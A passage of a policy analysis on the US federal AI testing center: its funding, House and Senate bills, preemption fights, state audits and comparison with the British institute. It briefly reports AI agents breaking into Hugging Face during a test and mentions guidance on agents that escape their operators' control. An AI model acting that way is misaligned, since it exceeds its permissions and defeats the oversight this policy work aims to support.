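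The confidentiality rules might even make the imbalance between reports on Chinese and American models permanent. The center could not publish information a developer had provided without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. These protections may persuade companies to share more. But it is unclear whether the center's own test results on an unreleased model would count as information the developer had provided, and a cautious government lawyer might decide that they did. The center could still publish its reports on Chinese models it had downloaded.

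The bill would also keep access voluntary. It gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power, so a company could still refuse a test or ignore its results. Passing the bill would therefore have protected the center from the kind of closure its supporters feared in February 2025, but most of what happened to it in 2026 would still have been legal.

### Why the bill stopped at $20 million

For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center, the same amount FedScoop reported for each of the two previous years. The center also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Transformer added half the loan to the appropriation and estimated that the center had about $15 million for the year.

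| Amount | Kind of money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Appropriation | Provided by Congress |
| $10 million over two years | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund | Counted as about $5 million for 2026 |
| $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorization in the AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved in committee; no House vote known |
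| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment to that bill | Withdrawn on June 25 |
| $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Authorization in the draft Great American AI Act | Never introduced as a single bill |

Only the first two rows list money the center could spend. A loan is a poor way to pay for permanent staff, since it runs out and may have to be repaid. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment that would have authorized appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", but she withdrew it.

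The $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill came from a procedural limit rather than an estimate of what the work would cost. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a House rule prevents a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which for the center was $20 million a year.

Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" at the committee's meeting, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered his amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer's sources said instead that the rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Either way, the committee never voted on the larger sum.

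The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also said he fully supported raising the funding level, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. But he warned colleagues against authorizing the center in a way that could "undermine future progress on the bill", which fits the explanation about the ceiling. Lofgren later said she would have voted for the $100 million, and Michael Kratsios at the White House also favored more resources for the center. The appropriators had more influence over the number than any of them, because they could limit what the bill authorized and would later decide how much of it to provide.

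The amount matters because the bill would give the center more to do. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding. That funding ratio would put the British budget somewhat below $90 million, which Obernolte's $100 million would have roughly matched. The Federation of American Scientists' fellow had estimated in 2025 that an enlarged center would need at least $67 million.

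The bill would let Commerce hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but again withdrew his amendment. Kratsios said that the experts the center needed could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty". Fifteen experts would be a large addition to an office of a few dozen people, but they would still be a small team for testing every leading American and Chinese model, along with agents and data centers.

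### The Great American AI Act and the price of preemption

Obernolte also had a broader proposal than the committee's bill. On June 4, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft incorporated the Senate bill's provision writing the center into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but it would have moved the center out of NIST and had it report directly to the Commerce Secretary. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) said the draft would "appropriate" $100 million a year, but Transformer described the money as an authorization, which would have left the center waiting for appropriators again.

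The draft would also have given the center a role close to that of a regulator. Its rules applied to frontier models, which it defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models that had over $500 million in annual revenue would have had to write plans for managing catastrophic risks before releasing a new one, and report critical safety incidents to the center. They would also have had to hire a private auditor, called an independent verification organization. The center would have licensed these auditors and received their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

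The draft counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, but it sets a lenient standard for managing such dangers. A developer would meet the standard if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and developers tend to expect large benefits from their own models. Transformer noted that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations either.

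In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that the override would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI and kept their general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

ARI and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had defended NIST's AI work together in March 2025, and ARI and SIIA could back the same Senate bill because it apparently did not override state law (MeriTalk lists no such provision). But the draft forced the center's supporters to confront their disagreement over preempting state law, which ARI opposed and the trade associations wanted.

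CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relied on CCIA's own assumptions.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court against state measures (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of the lawmakers was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill had died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said later (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). One safety group complained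 that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (headline summary of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Some in the industry objected that it went too far, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime".

A supporter of the center could still have thought it worthwhile to accept three years without stricter state rules in exchange for a federal office with ten times the money. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the state frontier laws, and it did contain federal duties on planning, incidents and audits. But the money was less certain than the preemption, which would have become law once the president signed it. The $100 million would have depended on appropriators who had just held the center's authorization to a fifth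 of that.

Most Democrats would not accept preemption that broad, and Transformer concluded that this had "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress. Obernolte and Trahan moved its contents forward in pieces, partly because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The part with the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill for audits and transparency reports. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office quoted praise for the bill from nine organizations, not including CCIA.

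The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That would give the department a clearer legal tool than the export controls it had used on Mythos. The Secretary could then issue an order in response to a warning from the center's testers.

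Splitting the draft between two committees created a new risk for the center. Its $20 million authorization went through the Science Committee, while the FRONTIER Act, which contained the audits, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress could pass the act without the larger budget, and the center, a small office, would then have to take people off its own tests to supervise auditors.

### Bills that would put the work in other departments

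Some House members considered moving the center out of Commerce. Transformer's sources said they might move it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The sources cited Commerce's conflicting duties to promote the industry and test its products, as well as Energy's supercomputers and national security experience. A move would not give the government more testers, and the center could lose some staff and its ties to NIST's other laboratories. The Science Committee's bill lets the Commerce Secretary study a transfer, but only to another part of Commerce.

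In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence. Developers would have to pause advanced work until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A department with binding powers could do far more than the center, but it would need to recruit from the same small group of specialists. The bills were still in committee in the autumn.

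Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, which is more an emergency authority than a form of testing. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill might not have covered that attack. The bill applies to incidents outside structured testing that involve systems a company offers to others, and the attack began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

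House Republicans proposed to strengthen the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one bill would create a board at the agency to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, and another would start a pilot program to recruit AI experts. These measures would help the government learn more about incidents after they happen. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would keep testing at NIST, which would lead a process to test and verify models.

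The June executive order had already given the National Security Agency a leading role in classified cyber testing. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the agency's director would both set the standard and decide which models met it, so nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. Liu proposed bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' fees. Liu also proposed that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Of the proposals for testing outside the center, Liu's would probably add the most to federal testing at short notice, because the laboratories already exist and work for the Defense Department, though the public might still see none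 of the results.

### State audits and the clearinghouse

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual audits of frontier models by independent third parties, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). It appeals to critics who distrusted voluntary testing because developers can refuse testing by the center but must comply with a valid state law.

An audit does not necessarily involve testing a model, however. Under the Great American AI Act's definition, for example, an audit can involve reviewing whether a company complies with the law and whether its risk plans, governance and monitoring are adequate. An auditor could do this by reading documents and interviewing staff, without measuring how well the model can break into computers. State audits can therefore expose a company that neglects its own safety plan, but they give the federal government no new ability to find out what a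 model can do. They would displace federal testing capacity only if members of Congress took them as a reason not to fund it.

Another problem is who picks the auditor. In September 2026, Caroline Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia proposed a federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job so that companies could not shop around for a lenient one. This goes further than the Obernolte and Trahan draft, in which the center would license auditors but developers would hire them.

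Siegel Singh and Garcia wanted private firms to do the testing partly because they thought federal agencies were losing their independence. They cited two Supreme Court cases, *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to remove a member of an independent commission. The center's experience in 2026 supports their worry, although the center had never been an independent agency.

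But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and a White House that could stop the center's reports could presumably pressure whoever assigned the auditors. That might be harder, since several private firms would hold the findings. A more immediate weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a company with something to hide could avoid an audit by not joining, unless a law such as the one in Illinois required it to hire an auditor.

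The clearinghouse would add federal capacity to supervise testing but not to conduct it. Officials with no testers of their own would find it hard to tell a good audit from a poor one, so the proposal would work best alongside a well-funded center. If it replaced such a center, the government would rely on companies' data and private firms' judgment, with no staff of its own to check either.

### Congress after the November elections

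Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress would begin on January 3, 2027, and any bill that had not become law by then would lapse.

Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's package before that date, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). He had suggested in September that the House could combine the pieces for a vote in December. Rep. Lofgren's office had also said in the summer that she wanted the House to take up the committee's bills before the Congress ended. Neither chamber is known to have voted by December 5 on a bill to write the center into law. Much of the legislative effort on AI that month went into restricting exports of advanced chips to China,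 after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

The election also gave Democrats who disliked preemption less reason to compromise quickly, since they could expect better terms in January. Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement. Her November 19 outline would replace its preemption with a federal minimum, so states could keep stricter laws, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, was drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a federal minimum.

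A floor would remove most of ARI's reason to object, along with much of what the trade associations hoped to gain. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said on December 1 that the real question was whether there was a "harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, replied in effect that Congress could create one by matching the strongest state protections.

Whitesides, the Democrat who had added autonomous AI research to the center's duties, became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, along with Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen House members had joined. The narrow bill to write the center into law had passed its committee with no votes against it, and the next Congress could pass it without affecting state law. It would still need the signature of the president, whose staff had found the center easier to manage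 without a law.

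## Which response did more to preserve government testing

In December 2026 the center still had no statute and no permanent director, but it had agreements with five leading developers and, as far as anyone outside can tell, a working team of testers. Whether the government could test more than in January 2025 depends on which part of evaluation capacity is measured and which later date is compared. The center was probably in its strongest position in May 2026, in the few weeks between its new agreements and the June executive order.

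AISI also started with one more agreement than NIST had announced. NIST had announced agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI, but in March 2025 Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, said on a podcast that AISI also had one with xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) cites sources who said the two sides had signed it under Biden. The May 2026 agreement with xAI was therefore not the first, and the number of developers with agreements rose from three to five.

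### Capacity at three dates

| Part of evaluation capacity | January 2025 | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024; 2025 budget unsettled | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | About $10 million a year; appropriation for fiscal 2027 unknown |
| Staff | More than two dozen | Unknown | Unknown; some departures and no permanent director |
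| Access to models | Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Agreements with the same three, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | No known withdrawals; extent of access before release unknown |
| Tests completed | Two published pre-deployment tests and one trial on a public model; unpublished tests unknown | More than 40 evaluations; share done before release unknown | Total unknown; testing still under way in July |
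| Publication | Technical reports on both pre-deployment tests | Detailed reports on two evaluations of Chinese models; none known since the renaming on an unreleased American one | Public reports paused in June; one on a Chinese model since |
| Independence | No known interference with tests | A director reportedly forced out by the White House | Reports halted by officials; informal reporting to the White House, according to two former officials; no finding known to have been altered |
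| Legal standing | No statute; executive order of 2023 revoked | No statute; tasks in the AI Action Plan | No statute; a bill through committee in the House; no role in the June order |

Access clearly grew, and testing probably did too. But the rise from two tests to more than 40 overstates the growth, because the first number counts only what AISI had published by January 2025 and the second includes confidential work. Testing also continued while AISI's staff were under threat. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it said AISI and UK AISI had tested the model beforehand.

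Funding barely changed, although the center had taken on work involving foreign models, AI agents and advice to federal buyers. The loan helped for only two years.

The gap in the staff figures matters more, because the center can't use its access without people to run tests. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said that NIST had fired over 400 people. His figure is far higher than the 73 probationary employees NIST dismissed in March 2025, and may include later layoffs. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, replied that he was not familiar with the firings (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*). Neither man said how many of those people had worked at the center.

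The center was already publishing less and losing independence before the halt on reports in June. The Commerce Department had never explained why the announcement of the May agreements disappeared from its website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the center was told to take it down while the White House worked out the June order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). The order does not mention the center. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer who now works for the security company HackerOne, said people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". The White House replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's agenda.

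The government was probably better able to warn officials privately about a dangerous model in December 2026 than in January 2025, because it had agreements with more developers and other agencies had joined the work. But outside researchers could learn less about how the government tested American models and what it found.

### How the predictions of summer 2025 fared

Neither the defenders nor the critics published forecasts, so the expectations below are what their positions implied.

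| Side | Expectation | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | The center would keep testing American models, some of them before release | Right |
| Defenders | The agreements would survive, and other developers might sign | Right |
| Defenders | Republican support could bring larger and more stable funding | Wrong so far |
| Defenders | Technical staff would choose their methods and report unwelcome results | Methods unknown; wrong about public reports on American models |
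| Critics | Published work would mostly cover foreign models and security | Mostly right |
| Critics | Bad results about American models would appear later and in less detail | Right about what the center published |
| Critics | Companies would have more influence over standards than universities or public interest groups | Unknown |
| Critics | Officials would cite voluntary testing as a reason not to make it compulsory | Partly right |

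Several of these views are compatible, so it would be a mistake to add them up. Defenders correctly expected the center to keep testing American models, but the public saw little of the results, as critics had said it would. Both views would be correct if the center tested American models privately and wrote publicly about Chinese ones.

The clearest result is that the defenders had failed to win a larger appropriation by December, although that could still change. The support they hoped for did exist, since a House committee voted 29 to 0 to authorize $20 million a year and several Republicans wanted more.

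Their expectation about independence is harder to judge. The center did publish some results favorable to Chinese models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking's win on a mathematics test. But the defenders' expectation was about unwelcome results on American models, and the center has published no recent reports that could test it.

The October 2026 guidance on agents that escape their operators' control counts against the critics' view that the center would ignore loss of control. The center has done no known work on discrimination since it was renamed. Developers' wish for secrecy could explain the lack of reports on unreleased American models, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of reports on those already on sale. No outside comments are known to have changed a standard against the industry's wishes.

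Lutnick's remarks at the June 2025 gala already gave the critics some support on compulsory testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a passage in which he ruled out regulation and promised to "enhance the voluntary models" of American innovation. The June 2026 order and the companies' September pact were also voluntary. But Lutnick's department also used export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline for nearly three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary testing would be an excuse to leave companies alone.

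### Kratsios' change of position

The critics' broadest claim, that the government was giving up on AI safety, seems to describe officials' intentions in 2025 better than it predicted what happened later. On July 24, 2025, the day after the White House released its AI Action Plan, Kratsios told a trade association audience that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that he wanted NIST to go "back to basics" by writing standards and developing ways to measure AI, which companies would then use to run evaluations themselves. He was especially dismissive of tests for existential risk.

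Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had helped write the Action Plan, which had just assigned the center to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. He may have said what his audience wanted to hear, or other officials may have wanted the evaluations more than he did. His remark would have surprised a reader of ARI's welcoming statement that June, but not a reader of Carvão's article.

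Kratsios then gradually became more supportive of testing. At the January 2026 hearing, Obernolte asked him whether Congress should write the center into law. Kratsios did not answer the question, but he called the center a "very important part of the larger AI agenda" and said it should focus on standards. Later in the hearing, he acknowledged that people would want to know someone had tested the models they used. By July he was telling Obernolte that the center needed money to recruit experts for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models", according to FedScoop.

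He may have shifted partly out of tact, because in July he was answering the sponsor of the bill to codify the center. But circumstances had also changed since January. Fortune (2026) attributed the administration's new interest in oversight mainly to concern about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find and exploit software flaws. Axios described the May agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, and neither outlet credited an advocacy campaign.

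The defenders' prediction that testing would continue and spread may have come true for a reason they did not give in 2025. They had argued that the mission survived because it had broad support. But the White House seems to have come to value testing more because a model frightened officials, which would probably have happened whether ARI had praised or condemned the renamed center.

### A campaign that both sides had joined

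Nothing Carson, Oduro or Carvão wrote after June 3, 2025, can have caused the decision to keep the institute, because by May 29 officials already had a draft press release that left it with largely the same responsibilities. The campaign of February to May could have influenced that decision, but it can't be credited to either side of the later argument.

ARI attacked the proposed cuts in February and praised the renamed center in June. The Center for Democracy and Technology defended AISI in February and criticized much of the Action Plan in July. The Center for AI Policy, which defended AISI most bluntly in February, shut down before it could side with either group.

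The effect of companies' support is also hard to separate from that of advocates' support. In October 2024, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) led a letter asking Congress to codify NIST's work on AI safety by the end of that year. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. If a member of Congress later defended the institute because of letters like this one, it would be hard to tell whether Amazon's signature or a safety group's had persuaded them.

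After June 3 the two responses diverged, and each had about 18 months to influence something else. The defenders' best claim to influence is on the Action Plan, because ARI said it had shared several of the plan's proposals with the administration. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked for national security evaluations in their comments that March, before the renaming, so ARI's help may not have been necessary. The defenders also backed a Senate bill to authorize the center. Their support may have helped it advance, but it had not become law.

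The critics are not known to have changed the center's remit. Their public pressure may have made later bills more ambitious, and some of their concerns about loss of control appeared in the House bill. But other supporters of the center shared those concerns, including the Federation of American Scientists' fellow who accepted the new name. On the record so far, neither response after June 2025 clearly preserved testing that would otherwise have stopped.

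### Why the administration kept the body

No official is known to have explained publicly why the U.S. Department of Commerce kept AISI instead of closing it. In June 2025 the department said that Lutnick was acting under the president's direction and that AI had great potential to strengthen the economy and national security. That is more a reason for giving the institute a new remit than for keeping its testers.

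The closest thing to an inside account is an Axios report from March 4, 2025, the day after the dismissals at NIST. Axios wrote that AISI had so far escaped them because of "congressional pushback, general support for it among the tech industry" and its staff's technical expertise. Axios did not say who had given it these reasons, and they concern the layoffs, three months before the renaming. They do not include advocacy groups, although those groups may have encouraged the pushback in Congress.

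If the groups' support had been decisive, one would expect them to have defended AISI by name and officials to have mentioned that support. ARI did defend AISI by name. The joint letter of March 10 did not mention the institute, but Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reports that ARI had sent a separate letter the week before to Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, supporting AISI, NIST and a national computing resource for researchers. ARI sent it in the week of the dismissals, probably too late to affect who lost their jobs but early enough to affect the decision announced in June. There is no known reply from Lutnick or Sacks. In its June statement, published by MacKenzie, ARI credited lawmakers, industry groups and the public.

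Companies' wish to deal with a single office would explain more of the center's remit. In June 2025, Commerce gave the center several of the tasks that Lehane had proposed in March for OpenAI's "front door". He wanted foreign models checked for "back doors or malign influence", and Commerce asked for a search for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The similar wording suggests that someone at Commerce had read the submission, though officials use "malign influence" about many foreign threats.

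The idea that industry wanted the institute also predates Trump's return. In a late 2024 speech, Biden's Commerce Department said that industry had "pushed for and supported" the safety institutes, and that their work helped avoid burdensome regulation. Lutnick made a similar pitch at the gala, describing a place companies would go voluntarily, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

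But the center could have been the companies' point of contact in government without having any testers. The companies also did not get what OpenAI wanted most, relief from state laws. And their support gave the center only limited protection. OpenAI called for a stronger center in June 2026, and about a week later news broke that officials had stopped the center's public reports. Perhaps the companies did not mind losing those reports.

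If the government instead kept testing because of concern about Chinese models, work on those models should have taken priority and survived when other work did not. Much of what happened fits this explanation. The center's most detailed reports since the renaming covered DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2, and the last of these came out during the pause. Obernolte praised the center in his opening statement of January 2026 and singled out only its evaluation of DeepSeek. But the center can download Chinese models with public weights, so a government worried only about China had no need to keep the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Concern about China therefore explains what the center published much better than it explains why testing of American models survived.

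Closing the center would also have saved very little, since its $10 million is about 3 percent of the $325 million that the administration proposed to cut from NIST. But low cost does not fully explain why it survived. A center kept only because it was cheap would probably have been ignored, whereas the White House named this one in 16 recommendations and later argued about who should direct it. Low cost also did not protect the staff from the threat of dismissal in February 2025. It may, however, have made it easy for a small push from Congress or a few companies to succeed.

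Officials who feared being blamed for ending AI safety would have stressed continuity. An early draft of the announcement did so and kept "Safety" in the name. The final version removed the word, and Lutnick spoke of AI safety as a matter of opinion that same evening. Even the Washington AI Network, a friendly host, wrote that Trump was "closing" the institute. Lutnick may have worried about annoying companies or the members of Congress most concerned about China, but in that case the explanation is their influence rather than public criticism.

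The remaining factor is the staff's expertise, which Axios listed. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official, had advised the new administration to keep people with that expertise because they could carry out its own policy. On this account, the technical employees would stay while the mission changed. That is very close to what happened, since the March dismissals reportedly spared technical staff and the center's testers went on to evaluate DeepSeek.

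Musk's agreement with AISI may also have helped preserve government testing. Some former officials and industry observers told Axios that the agreement was a good sign for the institute because Musk, who was leading the cuts, also owned one of its partners. There is no evidence that he intervened to protect the institute.

Expertise, industry support and pushback in Congress together fit the events of 2025 better than any one of them alone. Advocates probably contributed through industry and Congress, but nobody outside the administration can say how much. Commerce's internal messages from February to May 2025 might settle that question, especially if they show who asked NIST to spare the technical staff and which letters that person had read.

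### What the British institute can and cannot show

Britain's experience suggests that an institute can shift its focus from safety to security without giving up on testing. The government there also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, UK AISI, in 2025, and told it to stop working on bias and AI-driven disinformation. By July 2026, Transformer was describing UK AISI as the stronger of the two institutes, partly because developers had credited it with finding more vulnerabilities.

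This weakens the critics' inference from the name. It also suggests that defenders of the American center were right to judge a testing body by its work, though the British government went on paying for that work on a much larger scale. The two standard comparisons of the budgets look inconsistent at first, because they start from different American totals:

| Comparison | American total | Stated ratio | Implied British budget |
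|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million a year | American budget about one-eighth of the British | About $80 million |
| Transformer, July 2026 | About $15 million, with half the loan | British funding almost six times the American | Somewhat under $90 million |

The first comparison comes from the Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Mixing its figures with Transformer's gives the wrong answer, either $60 million (the Associated Press's $10 million times six) or $120 million (Transformer's $15 million times eight).

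A British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year would be roughly £60 million to £70 million, at $1.30 to $1.35 to the pound. Neither outlet cites a British budget document, so that range lacks official confirmation. The institute's initial £100 million does not confirm it either, because that sum was not an annual budget.

By Transformer's figures, UK AISI has more than three times the center's staff but less than six times its money, so it would have less than twice as much money per employee. A large part of the British advantage therefore comes from having more people, and an American budget of $20 million would not come close to closing the gap.

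The comparison between the two countries is imperfect. The US government also tests AI elsewhere, including at the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, so comparing only the two institutes understates what the United States spends. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually fund its institute without bargaining with separate appropriators. British ministers also have less to lose from a bad test result because most of the leading models are American, while Lutnick's department has to promote the companies that the center tests.

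UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, so formal power does not explain the difference. Its influence seems to come partly from its staff's ties to government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Closeness to political leaders has not stopped UK AISI from being useful to the companies it tests, and may have helped it, which complicates the complaint that the center's officials now report informally to the White House. But Leung's advisory role is public, whereas anonymous sources revealed the American arrangement after officials had already stopped the center's reports.

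Britain's experience is not evidence of which American response worked better, because the British government made its own funding decision and faced different groups. But UK AISI can give American officials a second source of information about American models. The two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, so UK AISI can pass on some of what it learns, as long as the British government is willing to share it.
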